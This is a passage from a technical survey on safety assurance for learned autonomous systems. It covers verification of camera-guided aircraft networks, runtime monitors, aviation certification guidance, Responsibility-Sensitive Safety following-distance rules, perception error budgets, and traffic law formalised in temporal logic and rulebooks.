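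Katz and colleagues report a guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds. This is the system-level property itself, proved with the steering network included, and it holds for every image the generator can produce.

The generator may not be able to draw every picture that matters, so the team calculated the distance from each training picture to the most similar picture the generator could produce. This matters for safety because a poor generator makes the proof easier. One of their generators showed signs of mode collapse, a common fault in which a generator draws almost the same picture whatever its inputs. A steering network has little difficulty with pictures that hardly vary, so a proof with such a generator could succeed but support almost no claim about a real runway.

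An assurance case that applies this proof to an aircraft relies on several substitutions. Pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane replace those from a real camera. A first generator, trained on 10,000 of those simulated pictures from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, replaces the simulator. A smaller network trained to imitate that generator then replaces it, because most verification tools can handle only simple network structures. The similarity measure compares the first generator's output with the simulated training pictures, so it provides no evidence about real pictures.

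*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), by ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, refines the same method by treating motion as continuous, so that the proof also covers the time between steering decisions.

### Calculating the picture from geometry

For a simple scene, engineers can calculate the picture instead of training a network to draw it. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), by Santa Cruz and Shoukry, does this for a network that lands an aircraft. It models a pinhole camera, in which light from each point travels in a straight line through a single hole. Suppose the camera is level, faces along the runway, and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. From 100 metres up, a runway corner 1,000 metres ahead and 20 metres to the left appears 1,000 × 20/1,000 = 20 pixels left of the middle and 1,000 × 100/1,000 = 100 pixels below the horizon. The aircraft's position therefore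 determines where the runway's edges appear in the picture.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry rewrite this camera model as a neural network and join it to the landing network, so existing tools can analyse both together with the aircraft's motion. Unlike a trained generator, the camera model needs no sample pictures, and an engineer can check it by measuring distances on a map. But a pinhole model of runway edges leaves out everything its equations don't describe, including glare, which made nearly normal light unsafe in the landing study by Li and colleagues. Each runway also needs its own camera model.

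Mitra and colleagues describe a more general method for road vehicles. It represents the surroundings as triangles, as computer graphics does. It divides the possible camera positions into regions within which the picture is identical, pixel for pixel, and runs the network once for each region. This avoids analysing the network's neurons, but the number of regions can be very large. A scene with 800 triangle edges took about an hour, and a realistic street would contain far more edges. A later version groups similar pictures and can handle larger scenes.

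### Monitors without the ground truth

A runtime monitor that checked a perception contract on every picture, and stopped the aircraft after a violation, would face the same problem as the proof. Checking whether an estimate lies in M(s) requires s, the aircraft's true position, and if that were available the aircraft would not need TaxiNet. Another sensor, such as satellite positioning, can sometimes supply the position, but the assurance case then depends on that sensor too.

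Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid the problem by generating a second assumption that refers only to the estimates. For the model with three bands, the resulting monitor has seven states. It starts in the state for an aircraft on the centreline and changes state with each estimate. If an estimate could lead to an error, the system aborts. They used PRISM to confirm that the modelled aircraft never violates either safety property while this monitor is running.

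The monitor does not need to be given the aircraft's true position because motion in the model is deterministic. The starting position is known, each estimate determines a command, and each command determines the next position. The monitor's seven states correspond exactly to the seven positions the aircraft can reach, so the monitor in effect calculates the true position by dead reckoning. On a real taxiway, wind and uneven braking would make the calculated position drift from the true one. The monitor's guarantee would then need a limit on that drift, or regular corrections from another source.

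The monitor also aborts often. For both versions of TaxiNet that the team examined, the chance of an abort approached 100% as taxiing time increased, though more slowly for the more accurate version. The monitor supports the claim that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, but a network that keeps triggering it is not very useful.

Another workaround is for the monitor to use the contract to calculate every true state that could have produced a given estimate. This set is called the preimage. If the contract allows an error of 1 metre and the estimate is 6.5 metres, the true offset is between 5.5 and 7.5 metres, inside the 8-metre limit. If the estimate is 7.2 metres, the true offset could be 8.2 metres, so the monitor should act. Mitra and colleagues report that researchers have used preimages in this way to help an aircraft recover during landing.

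A preimage monitor assumes that the network satisfies its contract, so it cannot detect violations of that contract. If glare makes TaxiNet estimate an offset of zero when the aircraft is 7.9 metres from the centreline, the monitor calculates a range of −1 to 1 and does nothing. The monitor protects the aircraft from errors that the contract allows, but separate evidence must still show that the network satisfies the contract.

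The third possibility is to monitor the conditions instead of the estimates. An aircraft can measure ambient light and calculate the sun's angle from the time and the direction of the runway. A monitor could therefore check whether the lighting is in the range for which Li and colleagues found a contract, without knowing the aircraft's exact position. Mitra and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns such a monitor when only some of the relevant conditions are measurable. The monitor can warn that the aircraft is leaving its operational design domain, but it cannot detect a problem that the domain's description omits, such as a dirty lens.

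### What aviation guidance asks for

Civil aviation already has strict rules for conventional software. In the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe explains that engineers refine each requirement into what he calls an actionable specification, which states precisely what the software must do. They can trace every refinement back to the original requirements and the safety analysis. Under DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software, developers of the most critical programs must also run tests in which every condition in the code takes every possible outcome.

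Goodloe argues that engineers do not know how to write an actionable specification for perception and should concentrate on systems they can specify. He allows one exception, which fits TaxiNet, where engineers may be able to specify other parts of the system well enough to ensure safe operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues go further by using the controller to derive conditions on the vision network itself. These conditions trace back to the requirement that the aircraft stay on the taxiway, and a developer can test them on any labelled picture.

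The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first usable guidance on machine learning in 2021, for systems that assist people, and later extended it to systems that share tasks with them. It asks developers to define the operational design domain, to derive requirements for the learned component and its data from the wider system's requirements, and to show how far performance may drop on new data. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that their probabilities could help fill a gap in quantitative evaluation for future certification. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still worked from a draft of the agency's guidance when they built their safety nets for collision avoidance.

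Industry has been preparing a companion standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through SAE International's G-34 committee and the European body EUROCAE. It is meant to do for learned components what DO-178C does for conventional software, by setting out a development process from system requirements through data and training to the installed model. Both texts changed repeatedly in draft, so an assurance case should name the edition it follows.

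Describing the operational design domain is probably the hardest of these demands to meet for a camera-guided aircraft. The landing study used only two quantities, ambient light and sun angle, and the safe range was already irregular. A real application would have to add at least rain, fog, wet tarmac, worn markings and the state of the lens, and would need labelled pictures for their combinations.

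## The safe-distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The braking rule from the earlier sections covers a stationary obstacle, but most obstacles on a road are other vehicles. How far a car must stay behind another vehicle depends on what the driver in front might do next. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for such situations. The three developed RSS at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

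Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires only that a car never causes an accident, because no car could guarantee never being in one. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing if they close in on it. RSS is based on the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care not to harm others, and it turns five common-sense rules into formulas. A car must not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must be careful where visibility is limited. If it can avoid an accident without causing another, it must do so.

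These rules limit what a planner may do without specifying how it works, so they apply equally to conventional software and neural networks.

### The safe following distance

Suppose two cars are driving one behind the other, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the front car brakes hard without warning. The gap that the rear car needs depends on the two speeds, v_r for the rear car and v_f for the front car, and on four limits:

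- ρ, the rear car's response time, here 1 second
- a, the most it may accelerate during that time, here 2 metres per second squared
- b, the least it must brake afterwards, here 4 metres per second squared
- B, the most the front car may brake, here 8 metres per second squared

The calculation assumes the worst case within these limits:

1. During the response time, the rear car is still accelerating. It covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second.
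2. It then brakes gently and needs another 22²/(2 × 4) = 60.5 metres to stop.
3. The front car, braking hard, stops within 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.
4. The gap must make up the difference, which is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

In general, the smallest safe gap is:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B), or zero if this is negative.

Comparing where the two cars stop is enough because b is smaller than B. Once the front car is slower than the rear car, it stays slower until both have stopped, so the gap can only shrink. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

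### The proper response and the proof

RSS defines a situation as dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. In the proper response, the rear car may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the gap is unsafe. The front car must never brake harder than B.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe, and it cannot hit the front car while the gap stays safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, it was safe a moment earlier, so the calculation above applies and the proper response prevents a collision. The response continues until the gap is safe again, with the rear car stopping and waiting if necessary, and the same argument then applies to the rest of the journey. The safe gap plays the same role as the invariants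 in the collision-avoidance proofs of Teuber and colleagues.

With many cars on the road, the planner applies the rule to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions so that these limits never conflict. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

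Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) defines a safe sideways distance between cars in a similar way to the safe distance from the car ahead. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close in both directions, and they must respond in the direction that became unsafe last. Further definitions cover junctions, pedestrians and road users hidden from view. If everybody follows the rules, no collisions happen, a result the RSS paper calls "utopia".

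### What the theorem guarantees

On a real road, where other people break the rules, the theorem guarantees only that the car will not be responsible for a collision, not that nobody will get hurt. In one example from the 2017 paper, a pedestrian facing a red light waits at a crossing while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that she will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. If she steps out when it is too close to stop, it could hit her without breaking any rule.

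In an assurance case, the theorem therefore supports the claim that the planner's driving does not cause collisions under stated assumptions. A top-level claim about how often the vehicle injures people also needs evidence of how often other road users violate those assumptions and what the vehicle does when they do. RSS requires the vehicle to take evasive action in such cases, but only if a suitable manoeuvre exists.

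There may even be nobody in a collision who is to blame. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car, and the car behind it has no room to swerve and hits the stationary one. The driver behind was entitled to assume that the swerving car was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The swerving driver broke the rules but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring every car to allow for a hidden stationary one, but at 30 metres per second that would need a gap of about 45 metres even with very strong brakes, and motorway drivers often keep much less.

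### Wrapping the rules around a learned planner

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, restates each RSS rule as a pair, a condition C and a proper response P, with one requirement:

whenever C is true, carrying out P from that moment leads to no collision.

The condition may refer only to present values, such as the current gap and speeds, so a computer can check it immediately. This turns a question about the future into one about the present, so the rules suit a runtime monitor.

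Hasuo recommends a simplex architecture, an older control-system design with three parts. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the car. A simple controller can carry out the proper response. A decision module checks the condition and switches between the two controllers. In the example, the network drives as long as the gap exceeds 56.5 metres. When the gap is about to become too small, the simple controller takes over and brakes, then hands back control once the gap is safe.

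The safety proof then covers only the decision module and the simple controller, so the network can be any size. The proof supports the claim that the vehicle follows the rules, but not that the network would follow them by itself.

Each rule covers one type of situation, such as a single lane or a junction. Where no rule applies, the network operates without the wrapper. Hasuo concedes that a complete set of rules would take enormous effort, but argues that an incomplete set is still useful and that a rule, once proved, could be used for decades. The mathematics will certainly remain valid that long, but the limits on braking and response times may need revision as vehicles change.

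### Machine-checked proofs

The 2017 proofs are ordinary mathematics, written by hand. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that nobody had written the rules themselves in a formal logic, so ambiguities could go unnoticed. It translates the rules into a deontic logic, a language for statements about obligations, so that software can check whether they are consistent. The translation covers the part of the planner that chooses manoeuvres such as "change lanes", but not the part that calculates the exact path.

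Hasuo also warned that people make mistakes in long proofs about complicated traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the following-distance rule in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs in differential dynamic logic. The researchers turned the verified model into Python code through steps that preserve its safety, and ran the code in a simulator. Monitors derived from the model measured how well the simulated cars agreed with it. In an assurance case, this reduces doubt about the proof and about the translation from formulas to software, but it provides no evidence that real cars behave like the simulated ones.

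Hasuo and colleagues developed a logic of their own, dFHL, which extends a classic method for proving programs correct to programs that control continuous motion. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains its basic statement:

{A} α {B} : S

If condition A is true when the driving program α starts, then α finishes, condition B is true at the end, and condition S is true throughout. This statement is an RSS rule when S is "no collision". B is new and can express a goal, such as having stopped at a particular place. The original rules don't require a car to reach a goal, so a car that stays parked satisfies them.

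*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an application to a car that has to pull over. Braking in its lane might be safe but would not get the car to the hard shoulder. The logic lets engineers verify each part of a manoeuvre separately. If both parts are free of collisions and the first ends in a state where the second may begin, the whole manoeuvre is free of collisions. The later work on intersections uses the same approach.

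### Reasonable assumptions about other road users

All these proofs depend on limits such as B, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should help to set them. A developer who chose the values alone could make almost any following distance count as safe.

IEEE 2846-2022, a standard for safety models in automated driving systems such as RSS, now covers part of this question. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes the standard's purpose as defining a minimum set of bounded assumptions about what other road users might reasonably do. One question, for example, is whether a vehicle should allow for anyone beside the road jumping in front of it at any moment. The standard also describes ways to check whether a safety model takes the minimum set of assumptions into account.

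Developers still have to find suitable numbers. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (IEEE 3321-2024) gives guidance on choosing them for a particular type of road and situation. The IEEE working group that wrote it has also completed an amendment to the original standard, 2846a-2025.

The standard provides a checklist of assumptions that a reviewer can expect to see in an assurance case. Following this checklist supports the claim that the developer has not overlooked a common type of behaviour. The separate claim that drivers on a given route stay within the chosen limits needs observations of traffic.

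### Safety against traffic flow

More cautious limits require larger gaps. In the example, if the planner sets no limit on how hard the front car may brake, it has to treat that car as already stationary, and the gap grows from 56.5 to 81.5 metres.

A shorter response time reduces the required gap. Hasuo quotes a response time of 0.3 seconds, with the other limits the same as in the example, which gives a gap of about 34 metres at 20 metres per second. If every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the required distance, a single lane would carry about 1,840 cars an hour instead of 1,170. This is a strong commercial reason to claim a fast response, so an assurance case needs measurements of the whole delay from the camera to the brakes.

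The limit on the front car's braking is harder to justify. Better tyres or brakes can increase a car's braking power, and the car behind has no information about them, as Koopman, Osyk and Weast point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). Intel, which then owned Mobileye, paid for the study. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than about 9.8 metres per second squared. If the front car in the example braked that hard, the required gap would be about 61 metres, and a follower at 56.5 metres would be too close.

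### Friction, slopes and collisions in mid-braking

The follower must also be able to brake as hard as the rule assumes. On a flat road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a car can decelerate at up to 4.9 metres per second squared, which is more than the 4 assumed in the example. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces this to about 3.9, and the proof no longer applies. Koopman and colleagues add that steering through a bend uses some of the same grip. Two cars on the same road may also have different grip, for instance when the leader drives in a cleared track and the follower's wheels are on ice beside it.

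They calculated gaps for two cars at 25 metres per second under different braking limits:

| The follower can brake by at least | The leader can brake by at most | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 0.3 g | 1.4 m |
| 0.6 g | 1 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 g | 1 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.05 g | No fixed limit | 727.2 m |

One g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. A single rule for every condition would have to require the last gap, which drivers would not tolerate on a dry summer road.

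Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can fail when the follower brakes harder than the leader. For example, ignoring response time, a follower travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 56.25 metres to stop, while a leader travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres. The formula therefore requires a gap of only 6.25 metres, but the follower is so much faster at first that it would close this gap in about 0.7 seconds. To avoid a collision, the gap has to be at least 12.5 metres.

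The theorem's proof assumes that b is smaller than B, so this does not refute it, but a programmer who copies the formula without that condition may implement an unsafe rule. Koopman and colleagues published an extended formula for the missing cases.

One way to handle changing conditions is to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into many smaller ones, called micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry roads, and another steep roads with patches of ice. Engineers prove that a following distance is safe in the worst case within each micro-ODD, and the vehicle uses the distance for the micro-ODD it is in. Near freezing point, for example, it could switch to the rules for ice before crossing a bridge.

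The proof then no longer depends on probabilities, although the choice of micro-ODD still does. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this might look like moving the uncertainty around, but defend it as cleanly separating what engineers can prove from what they have to estimate. This is useful in an assurance case because engineers can test a claim about how often the choice is wrong. But the vehicle has to estimate how slippery the road ahead is before it brakes there. Koopman and colleagues suggest occasional test braking, which measures grip only where the car has already been.

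### When perception reports the wrong speed

The formula uses true values, but the planner receives estimates. Suppose both cars are again driving at 20 metres per second, but the perception system estimates the front car's speed as 22. The planner then calculates that the front car needs 22²/(2 × 8) = 30.25 metres to stop instead of 25. This reduces the calculated gap from 56.5 to 51.25 metres, which is 5.25 metres too short.

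If the planner keeps exactly that distance and the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows, the rear car can follow the proper response and still hit the front car at about 6.5 metres per second. The vehicle has then violated the rule even though the planner satisfied it as calculated. A monitor that receives the same estimate could not detect the violation from the planner's inputs or outputs.

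If the error never exceeds 2 metres per second, the planner can subtract 2 from every reported speed. In this case it would use 20 and keep the full 56.5 metres. When the reported speed is correct, it would use 18 and keep 61.25 metres, almost 5 metres more than required. Such a bound is a perception contract like those for camera-steered aircraft, and engineers have to support it with measurements.

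As with the braking rule, a margin helps only with inaccurate measurements. It does not help with the other errors that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list, which are missed objects, "ghost" objects that do not exist, and misinterpreted objects, such as a red light that the system reports as green.

A small error in an object's measured position can change whether the planner reacts to it. In one example from the RSS paper, a stationary car is 150 metres ahead, and perception places it 5 metres to one side. The error is only about 3% of the distance, but it makes the car appear to be on the roadside instead of in the lane ahead. At 30 metres per second, the planner should already be braking at 3 metres per second squared, but it does nothing. The paper therefore proposes measuring sideways positions relative to the lane, because the lane determines whether the planner has to react.

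### Mobileye's separate argument for perception

Mobileye argues that perception failures are rare enough, but does not offer a proof that perception is correct. The argument uses the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average number of hours a system runs before it fails. Mobileye keeps separate MTBF figures for perception and the planner, and defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash.

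This definition leaves a gap between the two arguments. The wrong speed in the example leads to a crash only if the front car brakes hard, so it would not count as a perception error. But it makes the following distance too short, so the RSS theorem does not cover it either. An assurance case that combines the two arguments would also need a claim about errors that violate the theorem's assumptions without making a crash inevitable.

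The 2017 paper set a target of one fatal accident in a billion hours, a thousand times better than human drivers. A fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles to demonstrate this, so the paper separates perception from planning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that RSS can replace the driving test for the planner. Engineers can test perception on recordings, because what the sensors receive depends only slightly on which planner is driving.

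Redundant sensing reduces the amount of recorded data needed. If two independent systems each have a probability p of failing in a given hour, both fail in the same hour with probability p². For p² to be one in a billion, each system may fail about once in 32,000 hours. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence takes about 3/p hours without a failure, or roughly 95,000 hours, which agrees with the RSS paper's figure of about 100,000 hours.

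Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes how the company tries to make its camera system independent of its radar and lidar system. The company built one development vehicle that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, then combined the two systems. Many other developers merge all their sensors into a single picture of the surroundings, so one sensor's failure can affect the whole picture.

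*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) illustrates the possible gain. If each system fails with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, roughly the rate at which human drivers crash, the probability that both fail together is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 50,000 times lower.

That gain depends almost entirely on the two systems failing independently. Suppose 1% of each system's failures have a cause that also makes the other fail, such as heavy spray or an object that neither team thought to label. The chance of a joint failure is then about 2 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times what it would be if the failures were independent. To meet the target of one in a billion, at most about one failure in 33,000 could have a shared cause. Engineers would have to observe an enormous number of failures to demonstrate this, which would require the amount of testing that redundancy was meant to avoid.

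If the vehicle has two redundant detection systems and brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both systems miss it. However, it also brakes for every false alarm from either one.

Mobileye's human benchmark is about 50,000 hours between accidents with injuries. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* calculates this by dividing the 3.2 trillion miles driven in the United States each year by an average speed of 10 miles per hour and by 6 million accidents. At 30 miles per hour, the average that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used in 2017, the benchmark would fall to about 18,000 hours.

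Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, said in January 2021 that a vehicle has to be 1,000 times better than human statistics (Spencer, 2021, *Intel outlines AV limits of perception*). If humans have one failure in 50,000 hours, the vehicle can have only one in 50 million hours. To meet that target together, two independent systems would each have to run for about 7,000 hours between failures.

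The company's more recent methodology sets a lower minimum and adds a second condition. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) describe how safe is safe enough as a still unsettled question. According to *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, a trade summary of Mobileye's paper, the MTBF must be at least as good as that of human drivers, and the system must not take unreasonable risks. The developer must disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risks. The second condition matters because an average can hide a repeated fault, as SMIRK's overall miss rate hid its failures with the construction worker.

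These figures are all targets or calculations, so an assurance case would still need measured failure rates for each system and for the two together. In May 2026, Mobileye announced on its *AV Safety* page that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for SAE Level 4, where a vehicle drives itself without human supervision within its operational design domain. The assessment covered Mobileye's safety management system, so the certificate mainly supports claims about how the company develops and checks its vehicles.

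## Traffic law written in temporal logic

The developers of RSS wrote their own rules of careful driving, but traffic law already has rules that every driver must follow. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) explains that the law's wording is vague partly because courts have to decide cases with little evidence. The paper argues that exact rules make more sense for autonomous vehicles, which record the traffic around them.

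### From the statute to a formula

The team, at the Technical University of Munich, formalised rules for German motorways. They drew on the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice, and worked in four steps:

1. They collected the legal sources on each subject.
2. They rewrote each rule in more precise everyday language, so that lawyers could check it.
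3. They turned its terms into predicates, which are true or false for given positions and speeds.
4. They combined the predicates into a formula.

Section 4(1) of the StVO covers both the distance between vehicles and when a driver may brake, so it led to two rules. The rewritten distance rule requires a car to stay far enough behind any vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if that vehicle stops suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car has a limited time to restore a safe distance.

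The formula is in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to words such as "always" and "once":

G ( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3] ( cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in ) ⇒ safe_distance )

G means "at all times", O[0, 3] means "at some moment in the last 3 seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". The inner bracket therefore identifies the moment a cut-in starts. The whole formula requires a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle started to cut in during the last 3 seconds.

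The predicates have these definitions:

- same_lane: both vehicles occupy at least part of the same lane.
- in_front: the other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the car's front bumper.
- cut_in: the other vehicle overlaps several lanes, including the car's, and is pointing towards the car's side.
- safe_distance: the gap between the bumpers is greater than d.

With v for the car's speed and u for the other vehicle's, both in metres per second, the required gap in metres is:

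d = v²/(2 × 10) − u²/(2 × 10.5) + 0.3v.

This distance is similar to the RSS distance but simpler. It assumes that the car reacts within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 metres per second squared, and that the vehicle ahead brakes at up to 10.5. Every variable in the rule is a position, direction, speed or lane.

Maierhofer and colleagues list the braking limits, the reaction time and the 3 seconds as user-defined parameters. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, their values require a gap of 7 metres, while the RSS example in the previous section required 56.5 metres. Both are exact versions of "keep a safe distance", and an assurance case would have to justify whichever one it uses.

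### Six seconds on a motorway

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second when another car, travelling at a constant 28 metres per second, moves into its lane. The lane change lasts from second 1 to second 3. At second 3, the driver behind starts to brake, decelerating at 1 metre per second squared.

| Time (s) | Car's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Required gap (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
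| 0 | 30 | 16.0 | 16.7 | Rule does not apply (different lanes) |
| 1 | 30 | 14.0 | 16.7 | Excused (cut-in starts) |
| 2 | 30 | 12.0 | 16.7 | Excused |
| 3 | 30 | 10.0 | 16.7 | Excused |
| 4 | 29 | 8.5 | 13.4 | Excused |
| 5 | 28 | 8.0 | 10.3 | Violated |
| 6 | 27 | 8.5 | 7.2 | Satisfied |

The rule must hold at all times, so the violation at second 5 means the whole drive violates it. If the driver had started braking one second earlier, the drive would have satisfied the rule, with a gap of 10.5 metres at second 5 and a required gap of 7.2 metres.

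The exception also permits a dangerous situation. If the other car braked as hard as the formula allows at second 3, the car behind would hit it without having broken the rule. Satisfying the legal formula therefore supports the claim that the vehicle kept to the distance rule, but not that it could always avoid a collision. RSS, by contrast, requires a response as soon as the gap becomes unsafe.

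### How often human drivers broke the rules

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording of a vehicle lasts several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.93% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
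| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not turn round or reverse | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of these rules | 36.56% |

About 37% of the drivers broke the distance rule, and 63% broke at least one rule. The violation rates for the separate rules add up to 65%, so very few drivers broke more than one. A driver stuck close behind another car probably has little chance to speed.

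The three results of 100% are not very informative, because the recordings contain none of the situations those rules cover. The distance result depends on the parameters. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds suits a computer, but a longer one, which is more realistic for people, would have produced more violations. On the other hand, the formula has no exception for a driver who closes up shortly before overtaking, and its exception for cut-ins cannot apply if the cut-in started before the recording did.

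These figures show that a computer can apply the rules to real traffic, though they are not evidence about any autonomous vehicle. They also suggest that a planner obeying every rule would drive differently from most of the people around it.

The formalised rules cover only part of traffic law. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which formalises German rules for dual carriageways, noted that no comprehensive set of formalised rules existed. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff later extended the Munich approach to junctions with traffic lights, with signs, and with neither in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*.

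### Measuring how badly a rule is broken

A planner choosing between two illegal trajectories needs to know which is worse. Signal temporal logic, the language of Seshia and colleagues' emergency-braking formula, can supply a number. In their review *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) found it to be the preferred logic for traffic rules, largely for this reason. They write a speed limit as:

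G[0, T] ( v(t) < v_max ).

Robustness is a number that is positive if the drive satisfies the formula and negative if the drive violates it. For a speed limit, the robustness at time t is v_max − v(t). "Always" takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

The distance rule works the same way if the conditions about lanes and cut-ins are still treated as true or false. In the motorway example, the rule applies at seconds 5 and 6. The robustness is 8.0 − 10.3 = −2.3 metres at second 5 and 8.5 − 7.2 = 1.3 metres at second 6. The drive's robustness is the lower value, −2.3 metres. With the earlier braking, it would be 3.3 metres.

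A tester can search for the trajectory that minimises the score a planner would maximise. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) describes such a test of a real vehicle's software. In the test scenario, a pedestrian starts to cross the road, walks 4 to 7 metres, hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds and then continues. The tool VerifAI ran more than 1,000 variations in a simulator, checked each against safety formulas in metric temporal logic, and found several dozen violations.

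The researchers sorted the variations into regions that were clearly safe, clearly unsafe or marginal. They repeated examples from several regions on a test track, using the real vehicle and a robotic dummy. Several runs were unsafe, and in one the vehicle hit the dummy. The simulator broadly predicted which cases were dangerous, although the vehicle's path often differed significantly from the simulated one. The violations are evidence against the claim that the vehicle is safe in this scenario, while the runs that passed support the claim only for the variations tested.

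Robustness is a crude measure of how serious a violation is. It depends only on the worst moment, so exceeding the speed limit by 2 metres per second scores the same whether it lasts a second or an hour. Combining the distance rule and the speed limit with "and" also means comparing metres with metres per second, so engineers have to choose a scale. That choice can determine which violation the planner gives the highest priority to avoiding.

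### "Unnecessarily slow" and "without good reason"

To check the other motorway rules, the Munich team had to put numbers on vague terms:

| Term | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Braking abruptly | More than 2 metres per second squared |
| Impeding the traffic flow | At least 54 km/h below the speed the car could drive |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
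| Only slightly faster | Less than 20 km/h faster |

Where there is no speed limit, the formalized rule uses a suggested speed of 132 km/h, so a car on an empty motorway counts as unnecessarily slow when its speed drops to about 78 km/h. A planner can easily obey this limit, but an assurance case also needs a claim that a court would set the threshold at roughly the same speed. The evidence for that claim can come from legal opinions and past judgments, not driving tests.

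A phrase such as "without good reason" is harder to formalise because it needs a list of good reasons. The Munich braking rule permits abrupt braking if the gap to the vehicle ahead is too short or if that vehicle is braking hard. The formula covers no other obstacles, so a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared for a child on the road, with no vehicle ahead, counts as braking unnecessarily. Engineers can add people, animals and fallen loads to the list, but they can't easily show that it is complete. Salay and Czarnecki had a similar difficulty in defining a pedestrian.

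*Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) uses the theorem prover Isabelle to make vague legal concepts concrete and to generate monitoring code from the resulting definitions. Lawyers still have to judge whether those definitions match the law, because a proof cannot establish that.

### Crossing a solid line

A traffic rule with an incomplete list of exceptions is less dangerous if a more important rule can override it. Drivers often break minor rules for good reasons. Fremont and colleagues give the example of a failing vehicle that parks in a no-parking zone because that is the safest place to stop. A planner that had to satisfy every rule would have no permitted action in such cases.

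Rulebooks address this by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed them for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-ranked rule.

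Suppose an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop, and a double solid line separates the car from an empty lane. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line. With made-up numbers, the options might be:

| Option | Speed at collision | Time across the line |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 6 m/s | 0 s |
| Cross the line and return promptly | No collision | 2 s |
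| Cross the line and return late | No collision | 5 s |

Both options that cross the line rank above braking in the lane because they avoid the collision. The lower-priority rule against crossing the line then determines which of the two is chosen, so the car returns to its lane promptly. The rule therefore still affects the car's behavior when the car has to break it.

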